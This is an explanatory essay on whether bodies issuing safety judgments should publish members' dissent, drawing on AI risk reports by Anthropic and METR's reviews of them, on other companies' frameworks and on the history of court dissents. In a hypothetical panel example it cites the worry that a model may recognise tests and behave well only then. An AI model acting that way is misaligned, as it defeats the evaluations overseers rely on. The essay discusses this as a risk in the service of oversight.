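# Whether organisations should disclose internal dissent in collective safety judgments

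## What it means to disclose dissent

An organisation discloses internal dissent when it tells outsiders that some of its members disagreed with a judgment it issued in its own name. The best-known examples are courts, many of which print the opinions of outvoted judges beside the ruling. Any group that rules on safety, such as a panel of drug reviewers or a board investigating a rail accident, must decide whether to disclose dissent. Some AI companies now publish risk reports, in which they state and defend their judgment of the risks their own models pose. The people who write and review such a report may disagree about it, and the company decides whether to tell readers.

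### Judgments, dissents and concurrences

A group makes a collective safety judgment when it reaches a conclusion together about how dangerous something is and issues that conclusion as its own. Suppose a town sends three engineers to inspect a flood-damaged footbridge, and they report that it is safe to reopen. Their judgment is unified if the report gives that one conclusion in the name of all three and attaches no separate views.

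A dissent is a member's or reviewer's disagreement with the body's conclusion. For example, if a panel of engineers reports that a closed bridge is safe to reopen, one engineer might dissent because they think the water has washed gravel from under a pier. A concurrence is agreement with the conclusion for different reasons, or with less confidence in the stated reasons. Another engineer might distrust the load test the report relies on, but agree to reopen the bridge because only walkers use it. If the town later lets delivery vans across, her reason for agreeing will no longer hold, but the report will still read "safe".

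Dissent is also different from shared uncertainty. If all three engineers would say "probably safe, but we could not see the foundations", none of them dissents. An organisation can be open about shared doubts like this and still conceal a disagreement.

The text of a unified judgment also does not show how the group arrived at it. In *Minority Reports*, the philosopher of science Haixin Dang (2023) distinguishes consensus reporting, where every member accepts the text, from majority reporting, where the group publishes what most members think and omits other views. Members can also reach consensus by cutting whatever they disagree about. Dang's example is the Fourth Assessment Report of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that assesses climate research. Its scientists could not agree on how much melting polar ice sheets would add to sea levels, so they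 left that contribution out of their projection, and later observations were well above it.

### Levels of disclosure

An organisation can disclose internal dissent to different degrees. At the lowest level, it publishes only its conclusion. It can also acknowledge that members disagreed, without saying how many or why. A vote count adds the numbers on each side. An unattributed minority view explains what the dissenters think without naming them. A signed dissent gives its author's name and reasons. Some bodies go further and have every member give a separate opinion, a practice lawyers call "seriatim".

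Rules often combine several levels of disclosure. The European Court of Human Rights' *Rules of Court* (2025) requires every judgment to state how many judges made up the majority. Any judge who took part may also attach a concurring or dissenting opinion, or a "bare statement of dissent", which records the disagreement without giving reasons. The levels run only roughly from less to more disclosure, because a bare statement identifies the judge but omits the argument, while an unattributed minority view gives the argument without identifying who holds it.

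It also matters whether the rules allow members to publish dissent, even if nobody does. Dang describes the Many Smiles Collaboration, in which twenty-one laboratories tested whether facial expressions affect people's emotions. The organisers deliberately recruited believers and sceptics, and agreed in advance that members with substantial objections could publish them as a supplement to the paper. No one did, because the main text had dealt with the disagreements well enough. Readers who know about that arrangement can treat the missing supplement as some evidence that no substantial objections remained, which they couldn't do if the group never published dissents.

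### Five reviewers and one finding

In a hypothetical case, five reviewers at an AI company estimate the chance that a new model will contribute to a catastrophe at 0.1%, 0.2%, 0.2%, 1% and 5%. The company publishes the finding that the risk is "very low". Real companies use such labels. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, raised its estimate of one category of risk from "very low" to "low" in August 2026.

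The median, the middle answer when all five stand in order, is 0.2%, or one chance in 500. The mean is much higher:

(0.1 + 0.2 + 0.2 + 1 + 5) ÷ 5 = 6.5 ÷ 5 = 1.3%

The mean of the five reviewers' answers is 1.3%, or about one chance in 77, while the median is 0.2%. Most of the gap comes from the reviewer who answered 5%; the other four answers have a mean of just under 0.4%. The median does not reflect how alarmed that reviewer is. If that reviewer had answered 50%, the median would still be 0.2%, but the mean would have risen to 10.3%.

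The better summary depends on what one believes about the reviewers. Someone who thinks each of the five is equally likely to have the right number should use the mean, since it averages the chance of catastrophe over the five possibilities, but anyone who suspects that extreme answers are usually mistakes has a reason to use the median. "Very low" describes 0.2% better than 1.3%, but a reader can't tell from the label alone which figure the company had in mind.

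The reviewers gave probabilities, so counting votes requires a threshold for turning each probability into a yes or a no. Suppose the company has said publicly that "very low" means anything below 0.5%. By that threshold, three reviewers support the finding and two dissent. The company could print any of the following beside the finding.

| Level of disclosure | What the company prints beside "very low" |
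|---|---|
| Nothing | No further text |
| Fact of disagreement | "The reviewers did not all agree with this finding." |
| Vote count | "Three reviewers agreed with this finding and two did not." |
| Unattributed minority view | "Two of the five reviewers put the risk higher, at 1% and 5%. One expects our safeguards to fail more often than we assume. The other thinks the model may recognise when it is being tested, and behave well only then." |
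| Signed dissent | A statement by the reviewer who answered 5%, with that reviewer's name, estimate and reasons |

A reader who sees only the finding cannot tell whether all five people on the panel answered 0.2%. A statement that the reviewers disagreed rules this out, but it would also be true of a panel whose answers ran from 0.4% to 0.6%, where the disagreement hardly matters.

The vote count shows that the decision was close, but not how far apart the two sides were. Three answers of 0.4% and two of 0.6% would also produce a vote of three to two. The count also depends on the cut-off. If "very low" meant anything below 2%, the original five estimates would give a vote of four to one, and the reviewer who answered 1% would no longer be a dissenter. That reviewer might then write a concurrence, accepting the label while doubting the safeguards.

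A reader learns far more from the unattributed minority view. One reviewer in five puts the chance of catastrophe at one in 20, which is 25 times the median. The reader can also estimate the mean. The two higher answers add up to 6% and the other three are each between zero and 0.5%, so the mean must lie between 1.2% and 1.5%. The reasons are useful because other people can check them. For example, a researcher outside the company could look for signs that the model behaves differently when it recognises a test.

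When a dissent is signed, readers can better judge how much to trust it. The reviewer who answered 5% may have run the tests personally, or may come from another field and have seen only a summary. Readers can also compare the estimate with the reviewer's earlier ones, and journalists or legislators can ask the reviewer to explain it. But a signed dissent can mislead if it appears alone. If the reviewer who answered 1% doesn't sign a dissent, readers may mistake a three-to-two split for one person's objection. A company that publishes signed dissents therefore still has to decide whether to publish how many reviewers were on each side.

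### Who receives the dissent

Disclosing dissent involves separate decisions about how much to reveal and whom to tell. Possible recipients include a company's executives, its board, an auditor, a regulator and the public. The company could give its board the full signed dissent, give a regulator the vote count and tell the public nothing.

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) treats what to tell the public and where to escalate findings as separate decisions. It covers a closely related setting, in which independent evaluators work inside an AI company with access similar to an employee's. The public could receive no information, a statement that the review took place, a summary report or a detailed report. In escalation, the findings could go to a senior employee responsible for safety, an oversight body such as the board, or a government body.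 The paper also suggests that a summary report could set out unresolved disagreements alongside the findings.

Recipients differ in what they can do with a dissent. In the invented case, executives who read the 5% estimate could delay the release. If they did not, the board could overrule them. An auditor could check whether the company properly considered the reviewer's evidence, and a regulator could act on that evidence as far as the law allowed. Members of the public bear part of the risk but have none of these powers, though they can put pressure on those who have them.

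Many organisations that want to hear disagreement set up a dissent channel, a formal internal process for staff to record it and have it considered. The channel determines who inside the organisation will read the dissent, but not whether anyone outside will. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), for example, internal feedback on a risk report goes to the chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy and, after they approve the report, to the board and a separate oversight trust. An objection could reach all of them without any reader of the public report knowing about it.

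### Whistleblowing, resignation and outside criticism

An organisation discloses dissent when it publishes, beside its own conclusion, the disagreement of someone inside the organisation who helped to make or review the judgment. The public often learns about internal disagreements in other ways, which differ in who holds the view and who releases it.

A whistleblower goes around the organisation, or at least its ordinary chain of command, and usually alleges wrongdoing. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025) lists matters that an AI company's policy might cover, including breaches of the law, violations of the company's own safety framework, pressure to suppress safety concerns, and misleading statements to regulators or the public. The reviewer who answered 5% need not allege any of this, since the other four may have followed every rule and still be mistaken.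 Dissent and whistleblowing do overlap somewhat, because the institute's list also includes credible safety concerns that involve no breach of a specific policy, and a dissenter whom the company ignores may become a whistleblower. *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2024), an open letter from AI company staff, called on companies not to retaliate against employees who publicly share confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

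Someone who resigns in protest makes their disagreement visible but loses their place in the group. Dang notes that scientists commonly face this choice when they write papers together, since a co-author who rejects the majority's conclusion can take their name off the paper or leave the collaboration. A minority report lets a dissenter object and stay in the group.

Outside critics had no part in the judgment they criticise. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, was such a critic when it reviewed a section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR observed that Anthropic had based its conclusion about the model's capabilities mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff. Readers can learn from such a review that an argument is weak, but not whether anyone inside Anthropic had made the same objection before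 publication.

Some documents are borderline cases. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) concluded that one kind of risk from the company's models was very low but "not fully negligible", and Anthropic released two reviews with the report. METR wrote one, which counts as outside criticism even though Anthropic helped to publish it. Two named Anthropic employees, Daniel Ziegler and Evan Hubinger, wrote the other. An internal review like this already has the form of a separate opinion, and it would be a signed dissent if the reviewers rejected the report's conclusion.

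### The three positions

There are roughly three views on what organisations should do with dissent. Advocates of speaking with one voice think members should argue in private and the organisation should then publish a unified judgment. Advocates of signed dissents want the organisation to publish disagreements beside its conclusion, with names and reasons. Dang takes this view of scientific groups and insists that both majority and minority positions be signed. Advocates of limited disclosure would tell outsiders that members disagreed, and perhaps how many did and why, but withhold their names.

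The camps disagree about whether the public trusts a finding less when it can see that experts were divided, and whether that would be bad if the finding was weak to begin with. They also dispute whether reviewers who expect to appear in print speak more freely or more cautiously in committee. Another question is whether a published dissent makes executives answer for the risks they accept or merely gives critics something to quote after an accident. Finally, the camps differ over how far courts can serve as a model for AI companies. Unlike a judge, who rules on other people's disputes, an AI company that publishes a risk report is judging its own product, often with reviewers who are also its employees.

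## What AI companies say about internal disagreement

Anthropic asks outside reviewers to publish their disagreements with its risk reports, but its Responsible Scaling Policy does not require it to publish feedback from its own staff.

### How a risk report moves through Anthropic

Version 3.4 of the policy, which took effect on 8 July 2026, commits Anthropic to a risk report every three to six months. Employees who know the subject assess the risks and write a draft. The company then asks other staff to look for weak methods, gaps in the analysis and claims that need more evidence. It usually consults some trusted outsiders as well. The drafters may use the comments to improve the text.

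The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what to do with the models. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that elects most of the board, receive the report and the feedback only after these decisions.

This order has one exception. Anthropic might argue that its models add little danger because competitors' models would pose much the same danger anyway. If that argument plays a major part in a decision to go ahead, the board and the trust must both approve the report.

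Anthropic then publishes a version with some passages removed for legal reasons, to protect trade secrets or privacy, or to avoid spreading dangerous information. It must disclose each redaction and tries to give a brief reason. At least 200 employees receive the full text, and other staff with ordinary clearance receive a version with few redactions.

Suppose the reviewer who put the chance of catastrophe at 5% in the earlier example worked under this procedure. The reviewer writes that the model may behave well only when it recognises a test. The drafters add a paragraph about that possibility and keep the finding of "very low". Executives, directors and trustees can see from the feedback that a reviewer put the risk at 5%. The public sees the new paragraph and may well assume the drafters thought of this limitation themselves.

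The policy also provides a narrow dissent channel. Staff can report suspected breaches of the policy, by name or anonymously, and at least one recipient is an executive outside the officer's chain of command. The company promises to investigate promptly, protect the person from retaliation and update the board every quarter. Anthropic (2026) posted new reporting rules in March that also let employees make informal inquiries about possible violations. But an employee who thinks a "very low" rating should have been "moderate" may have no breach to report. Anthropic also promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop people raising safety concerns in public, but an employee who does so speaks individually and outside the report.

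Outside reviewers are in a much stronger position to voice disagreement. They receive the report within a week of the board and the trust receiving it, and Anthropic asks them to publish their comments within 30 days. They must address whether the report contains enough information, whether its reasoning is sound, whether they disagree with any key claim and why, and how the company could reduce the risk. They also assess the redactions, including whether a missing passage is relevant to one of their disagreements. The trust approves the reviewers, who cannot have a financial interest in Anthropic. They can publish anything except confidential information, including complaints about how the company treated them.

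The policy requires this kind of review only when the report covers a model that Anthropic believes has crossed its threshold for automating AI research, and the public version is so heavily redacted that an outsider could not judge the conclusion from it. The trust can request a review at other times, but that review may be private.

### What Anthropic has published about its internal reviews

Anthropic came closest to publishing a staff dissent in 2025, when it released an internal review with its pilot report on sabotage. The review came from its Alignment Stress-Testing Team, employees who check the company's safety arguments. Bowman and colleagues wrote that this team and METR, which also reviewed the report, both endorsed its estimate of the risk but doubted some of the arguments and evidence. Bowman and colleagues did not accept every concern in the two reviews and said that more time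 and discussion could have settled some of the disagreements, but they chose to publish without waiting for a consensus. In a later talk, *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, Bowman said the internal team disagreed with some framings but agreed with the conclusion, which makes its review a concurrence rather than a dissent.

In its pilot report, Anthropic (2025) gave no figure for the risk because it did not think anyone understood the routes to catastrophe well enough for the company to reach a consensus on one. Readers can tell from this that a single number would have been contentious, but not whether the people involved would have differed by a factor of two or a hundred.

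Later internal reviews are harder for the public to see. In February 2026 Anthropic published a sabotage report on its model Claude Opus 4.6. It let the Stress-Testing Team read the redacted passages, and the team again wrote a review. METR (2026) received a draft of that review and listed it as non-public evidence. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* discloses that Anthropic also gave METR an internal review of the broader risk report it published that month. METR's documents confirm that both internal reviews existed but do not reveal what the employees concluded.

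For the broader report, Anthropic asked 16 employees whether Claude Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. At first, eleven chose the lowest available answer, a chance of less than 50%, and five did not. Anthropic contacted those five again, then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. It explained that the five had been thinking of a different or easier threshold, or had lowered their opinion of the model on reflection.

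METR found the final claim was wrong in one respect, because one of the five had never directly answered the question. An accurate summary would have been that 15 people put the chance below 50% after the follow-up and one gave no direct answer. METR also worried about the follow-up because Anthropic went back only to people whose answers implied more risk, and employees may feel more pressure in a conversation than in a survey. METR had no reason to think the pressure had been strong in this case, though it saw only summaries of the exchanges.

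Going back to people who seem to have misread a question can be innocent, and Anthropic had disclosed the five first answers in its system card, a technical document it publishes with a model. The problem is the word "none". If a company printed the first and final answers side by side, readers could decide whether the five had corrected a mistake or given in.

Even 15 sincere answers below 50% would not show that the staff agreed, because someone who put the chance at 49% would have ticked the same box as someone who put it at 0.1%. METR recommended adding an option for chances below 1%, or letting people enter any percentage.

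The next broad risk report, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026), included a different sort of internal review. In one section Claude, the company's own model, reviews the assessment of misalignment, the danger that a model will pursue goals its developers did not intend. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic gave a copy of its Mythos 5 model access to internal messages, documents and code, then asked whether the draft misrepresented, omitted or over-redacted what the company knew. The review took 24 minutes and begins with a declared conflict of interest. Such a search could in principle find an objection that the drafters had ignored, since it covers the channels where employees talk to each other, but it's a poor substitute for asking them. The chapter has headed sections for its limitations and for Claude's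 review, but none for disagreement among staff.

In the same report, Anthropic raised one category of risk to "low" but added that its arguments probably still supported "very low". The Next Web reported that the company made the change to reflect uncertainty, without new evidence. Everyone involved may have become slightly less confident, or a few people may have become much less confident while the rest had not changed their minds. In the second case, a reader would want to know what was worrying those few people.

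### METR's disagreements with the reports

METR has published several reviews of Anthropic's reports, which describe disagreement in more detail than anything Anthropic has released about its own staff. METR assesses whether each report contains enough information and whether its reasoning supports its claims, then grades every objection by severity. A minor issue is very unlikely to change the report's main conclusion. A significant issue creates real uncertainty about some claim but leaves the conclusion standing, and a critical issue would probably affect the conclusion. METR recorded no critical issues in its reviews of the 2025 pilot and the February 2026 risk report.

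METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) agreed that the risk was low but found Anthropic overconfident about how much its tests and monitoring could rule out. The published review lists nine minor issues and three significant ones, down from 17 and six in an earlier version. Anthropic had since revised its report and METR had added some new objections, so the final list shows what remained after two months of argument. METR gave the earlier totals in a footnote, without which readers would not have known that the number of significant objections had halved.

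Some of those exchanges changed the report's facts as well as its wording. Anthropic first told METR that one potential problem in how it had trained its models was negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the problem might not have been negligible, and revised the relevant sections.

METR also tried to check whether employees' accounts matched Anthropic's written answers to its questions. It asked to interview employees who had not seen those answers, and Anthropic called for volunteers. By publication, METR had completed one interview, in which it noticed no substantial inconsistencies. It also asked about whistleblowing, and Anthropic replied that it had received no reports of non-compliance related to sabotage. This is thin evidence about dissent, because METR interviewed only one employee and the whistleblowing answer covers only breaches of the policy.

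In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR found the evidence in the Opus 4.6 sabotage report generally clear and suggested more analysis in some places.

METR's May 2026 review of the broader February report was tougher, and closely resembles a concurrence. METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating scientific research was very low, but did not think Anthropic had shown this. It would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based on the report alone. It agreed because its own tests suggested the model was not capable enough, and because the public had used the model for months without any credible report of it automating a dangerous field of research.

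Those reasons matter for later decisions, much as it mattered that the engineer in the earlier example approved the bridge only for walkers. Months of uneventful public use are no guide to a new, unreleased model that a company runs internally. Someone who saw only "agree" in METR's assessment could easily think Anthropic's method had passed the test and would work next time.

METR published two versions of this review. The first covered the report as METR received it. The second took account of corrections that Anthropic was expected to make, which removed one significant issue and one minor one. METR recommends reading the first. A company may deserve credit for fixing an error, but the first version still lets the public see that an outsider had to point it out.

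Anthropic had argued that its model could not fully automate AI research. In the May review, METR objected that AI might speed up research dramatically even while humans still chose its direction, and that this could be dangerous too. This objection became more important later.

By November, the main dispute was over that kind of speed-up. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that Anthropic's models as of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, by Rodriguez, recounts that Anthropic's August report had taken the opposite view on the threshold. Anthropic's policy sets it at roughly double the normal pace of AI progress, provided that AI's contribution to research could plausibly have caused much of the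 increase.

This disagreement can have consequences even though both sides call the risk low, because it is about whether a model has crossed a threshold. A model that crosses it counts as "highly capable" under the policy, which is one of the two conditions for a compulsory external review. Anthropic's judgment about whether it has reached the threshold therefore affects how much outside scrutiny it must accept.

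The evidence leaves room for honest disagreement. METR's best estimate was that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before October 2025, but Rodriguez reports a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. On 10 November, five days after METR published, Anthropic stated in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. This brought the two organisations' positions closer, though they did not necessarily agree about July.

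### Who controls what a reviewer can publish

Reviewers who rely on a company for confidential evidence usually have to accept conditions on publishing disagreements. Anthropic had the right to veto METR's May 2026 review but did not use it. It had the same right over an October review of the August report's misalignment section. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclosed this in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, and stated that Anthropic had redacted nothing and that they had changed none of their conclusions. Their statement is reassuring about the text they submitted, but it can't show whether a reviewer who knows about a veto writes a more cautious draft.

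Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from METR's November assessment of research speed, though METR could freely publish its main conclusions. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. It includes a table of the important evidence that METR could and could not discuss. It also notes that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very uncertain about it.

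Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the redactions in a post that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder for others to check, but argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would have exposed commercial secrets and shown other developers how to go faster, increasing the risks that worried METR. This serious argument also applies to dissents, because an employee's best reason for disagreeing may be the fact the company most needs to keep secret. The public would then get something closer to the European Court's bare statement of dissent.

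METR used a different arrangement for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which examined the danger from AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR first wrote a private report for each company. The companies could then approve which non-public evidence METR would use, according to its announcement, reposted as backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*. METR stated that no company had withheld further information important to METR's conclusions, except where the public report noted otherwise. This statement helps readers judge whether crucial evidence is missing. But a company and METR could still argue over a private report without anyone else hearing about it.

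In October 2026 Anthropic agreed to looser terms for the evaluator METR, after researchers and evaluators complained that AI companies had too much influence over independent reviews. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that six METR employees received company hardware, office space and access broadly comparable to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors. They can publish their findings, including disagreements, under METR's name without prior approval, subject to limited redactions for matters such as customer data and some details of model design. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy gives no similar right to the employees who review a risk report.

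### OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the law

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes a Safety Advisory Group of senior staff, which recommends what safeguards a model needs before release. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive chooses, can approve or reject the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees these decisions. OpenAI promises to publish its reasons for releasing a model, but the framework contains no promise to disclose that leadership rejected the group's advice or that members of the group disagreed with each other.

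Google DeepMind also relies on internal bodies. Under its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), corporate councils review the company's response when a model approaches a dangerous level of capability. The company aims to inform the relevant government authorities if a model poses a serious, unaddressed risk to public safety. The framework has no rule for publishing disagreement within a council.

The European Union's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), a voluntary code that all three companies have signed, commits them to telling the regulator far more than the public. Signatories send the European Commission's AI Office a report on each of their most advanced models, including their reasons for accepting the remaining risk and any reports from independent evaluators. They publish a summary only if that is necessary for assessing or reducing the risk. The code also calls on companies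 to let staff challenge decisions about risk, but it does not call on them to publish the challenges.

California's SB 53, a law on advanced AI that took effect in January 2026, requires developers to publish more than the code does. When a large developer releases a new frontier model, it must publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessment and disclose how far outside evaluators were involved. Neither the code nor the California law requires a company to disclose whether the people who made the assessment agreed.

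### Disagreement outside the official reports

In the autumn of 2026, people at these organisations also gave their views in essays and posts between formal reports. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the AI industry to slow down to let safety measures catch up. ETV Bharat pointed out that METR was then studying how fast Anthropic itself was speeding up. When the findings came out, McCandlish wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He did not specify which ones, and Anthropic had not yet published its updated position on the threshold. His post is therefore weak evidence of any split within the company, but the public learned more from it about one senior person's thinking than from the August report.

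At METR, too, a staff member expressed a firmer view than the organisation's formal review, which found it plausible that Anthropic's July models had crossed the threshold. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes a comment by Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR. After reading her colleagues' report and Anthropic's policy, she thought that the threshold appeared to have been crossed already. Her comment drew on evidence up to October and the review was about July, so the two do not conflict. An outside evaluator that publishes a single collective judgment must still decide whether to disclose its members' differing views, just as the company it reviews must.

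People write posts like these only if they feel able to. A co-founder can comment on a sensitive report under his own name with little risk to his job, but a junior employee who gave the most worrying answer in an internal survey is in a much weaker position. That employee may be the person whose reasons outsiders most need to hear.

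## How courts moved between separate and single opinions

Lawyers have argued since the eighteenth century about whether judges should publish their disagreements, even though judges tend to be harder to dismiss than a junior employee who objects to a company's risk report. Courts have switched between separate and single opinions several times, and the people who made those choices often wrote down their reasons.

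### Lord Mansfield and the first American justices

For centuries the judges of the Court of King's Bench, a senior English court, gave their opinions aloud, one after another. To learn what the court had decided, a lawyer had to count the votes and then look for reasoning that most of the winning judges shared, and sometimes there was none. Suppose one judge found for a merchant because his contract was valid, another found for him because the other side had waived its objection, and a third found against him. The merchant would win two to one, but other traders still wouldn't know whether contracts like his were valid.

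Patrick Bumatay, an American federal appeals judge who has written more than 50 dissents, defends dissent in *The Value of Dissent* but accepts that the old separate opinions left the law unclear. Poor records made this worse. He explains that England had no official case reports until the eighteenth century, so lawyers relied on notes that other people, possibly law students, took in court.

Lord Mansfield, who became chief justice of the King's Bench in 1756, wanted commercial law that traders could rely on. He had the judges argue in private until they agreed on both the result and the reasons, and the court then issued a single opinion. He wanted a single opinion mainly for the guidance it gave, since someone insuring a cargo needs to know the rule in advance and separate opinions could state it differently.

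The judges on Mansfield's court avoided a final split for thirteen years. In 1769, in Millar v Taylor, Joseph Yates disagreed with Mansfield and two colleagues about whether authors had a permanent copyright in their books, and the judges gave separate opinions. The majority upheld permanent copyright, but the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, rejected it in 1774. Booksellers who had read Yates's dissent had some warning that the ruling might not last. Mansfield's successor let separate opinions return, and English appeal judges still write them.

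When the US Congress set up the federal courts in 1789, it made no rule about how the Supreme Court should deliver its decisions. Under John Jay, the first Chief Justice, the justices generally gave separate opinions along with a short summary of what they agreed on. Oliver Ellsworth, who took over in 1796, wanted a stronger national government and preferred Mansfield's method. His court issued more than 70% of its decisions as unsigned opinions of the whole court, but most of these were in simpler cases. In prominent constitutional cases, the justices wrote separately about half the time.

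John Marshall, Chief Justice from 1801 to 1835, made the single "opinion of the Court" normal. He also put an author's name on it, almost always his own. Bumatay writes that Marshall thought a unified voice would give the court more authority and legitimacy. Mansfield's reason was that a single opinion gives a clear rule, which helps people who already intend to obey the court. A show of unity may also sway people who are reluctant to obey.

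Marshall's court issued more than a thousand decisions, and about 93% were unanimous. The justices lodged together in a Washington boarding house for about two months a year and discussed cases over meals, which probably made agreement easier. The court also had to hear many routine disputes over property and contracts. A modern court that chose only the hardest cases could not expect to agree as often, even if its members got on well.

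### Jefferson's objections and Johnson's dissents

Thomas Jefferson, president from 1801 to 1809, thought Marshall's method let judges escape responsibility. In a letter to a newspaper editor, *To Thomas Ritchie Monticello, December 25, 1820*, he complained of opinions "huddled up in conclave, perhaps by a majority of one, delivered as if unanimous". Federal judges served for life, and experience had convinced him that impeachment was an empty threat. He believed that public opinion was the only remaining check, and that the public could not hold a judge to account without knowing what that judge thought. He recalled a bill that would have required each judge to give an opinion openly and then file it in writing.

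Jefferson hoped that the justices he appointed would resist Marshall. He fumed when they seemed to meekly follow Marshall instead (Urofsky, 2012, *Introduction*). In the article Urofsky was introducing, the law professor Mark Killenbeck reconstructs how Jefferson tried to change the mind of one of these justices, William Johnson, in letters of 1822 and 1823.

In October 1822 Jefferson told Johnson that separate opinions had shown whether the judges were united or divided, so lawyers could give a precedent more or less weight. He said each judge had also had to give reasons, which exposed "the lazy, the modest & the incompetent". The following March he added that every judge should prove by his reasoning that he had read the papers and thought for himself.

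Jefferson believed the justices were moving power from the states to the federal government, and Killenbeck thinks he hoped to isolate Marshall by making every justice give his own opinion. Bumatay notes that the confusion caused by separate opinions also helped restrain the federal courts. Someone who wants a weak court may therefore see unclear law as an advantage. But Jefferson's point about precedent holds whatever his motive, because a later lawyer has good reason to treat a ruling that passed by one vote as less secure than a unanimous one.

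Johnson replied in December 1822. Judges on his former court in South Carolina gave separate opinions, and he was surprised to find Marshall delivering nearly all the opinions in Washington, sometimes even after voting the other way. If Johnson was right, a reader could not assume that even the author of a single opinion agreed with it.

When Johnson first disagreed in public, his colleagues lectured him for the rest of the session about the indecency of judges attacking one another. They warned that Virginia's appeal court had lost its reputation that way. Johnson told Jefferson that he had to give some ground or lose all influence in the justices' private discussions. Eventually, he claimed, he persuaded them to let one justice write for the majority and leave the others free to add their own opinions, which is still the Supreme Court's practice.

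Killenbeck doubts that Johnson deserves the credit. The court had begun to abandon separate opinions before Marshall arrived, and its workload later became too heavy for Marshall to write every opinion. Johnson was also less subdued than he suggested. He wrote six dissents and six concurrences in the three terms after his first dissent.

Johnson also had a good objection to Jefferson's plan. He did not think compulsory separate opinions would drive incompetent judges off the bench, because cleverer colleagues would write opinions for them to secure their votes. Readers can tell from a signature who takes responsibility for an opinion, but not necessarily who did the thinking. Johnson preferred to cut the court to four members, which would have made tied votes more likely.

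In April 1823 Justice William Johnson promised to write separately on important constitutional questions. Jefferson rejoiced at the example in his *Letter from Thomas Jefferson to Justice William Johnson* that June. Johnson wrote almost 80 more opinions before he died in 1834, and 27 were dissents or concurrences. Jefferson had wanted justices to write separately because he expected them to defend the states. But in the first major separate opinion, on a steamboat monopoly in Gibbons v. Ogden (1824), Johnson agreed with Marshall's result and argued for an even stronger federal power over trade.

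### Why American dissents multiplied

Early dissenters often sounded apologetic. In 1805 Bushrod Washington wrote the first dissent of Marshall's time. He said he owed it to himself, and to the people his dissent might harm through expense and delay, to show that he had not formed his view carelessly.

This restraint weakened under Marshall's successor, Roger Taney, and the share of divided decisions doubled to about 15%. In Dred Scott v. Sandford (1857) the court held that black Americans could never be citizens. The justices wrote six concurrences and two dissents besides Taney's opinion, so readers again had to sort through one opinion per judge. Benjamin Curtis sent his dissent to the Boston press on the day of the decision. According to Bumatay, the hostility that followed drove Curtis to resign within six months, even though nobody could have dismissed him for his opinion.

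In 1924 the American Bar Association discouraged dissent in its Canons of Judicial Ethics, drafted by a committee that Chief Justice William Howard Taft chaired. In Canon 19, the association urged judges on the highest courts to seek "solidarity of conclusion" so that their decisions would have more influence, and told them not to value their own reputations above the court's. It allowed dissent over conscientious differences on fundamental principle. Researchers have since tested the canon's premise, that division weakens a ruling, in survey experiments on divided courts. The canon was advice and could not bind the Supreme Court. The association left this guidance on dissent out of the code that replaced the canons in 1972.

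By then the justices had long ignored it. Bumatay takes his figures from the law professor M. Todd Henderson, who found dissents in 7% of the court's cases from 1801 to 1940 and in 52% from 1941 to 1997.

A court can look deeply divided, with a dissent in 52% of its cases, even when each justice accepts the great majority of its decisions. Suppose each of nine justices has an 8% chance of dissenting in any case, independently of the others. The chance that all nine agree is 0.92⁹, or about 47%, so about 53% of cases will have at least one dissent. If each justice's chance is 0.8%, the figure falls to 7%. Real justices influence one another and often dissent in groups, so these figures are not estimates of their behaviour.

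Legal History Blog's *Henderson on Judicial Dissent* (2007) includes Henderson's summary of the usual explanations of why judges dissent. Judges may hope to persuade later judges or politicians, or think that a court gains legitimacy by showing how it deliberated. Less flattering explanations are that judges with large egos and life tenure will inevitably dissent, or that dissents let the majority make bolder rulings. None of these easily explains the timing, since justices in 1830 also had large egos and life tenure.

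A change in the court's workload explains more. In 1925 Congress let the justices choose most of their cases, so they could leave easy ones to lower courts. Hard cases should produce more disagreement, but disagreement didn't rise sharply until about fifteen years later, so the change can't be the whole explanation.

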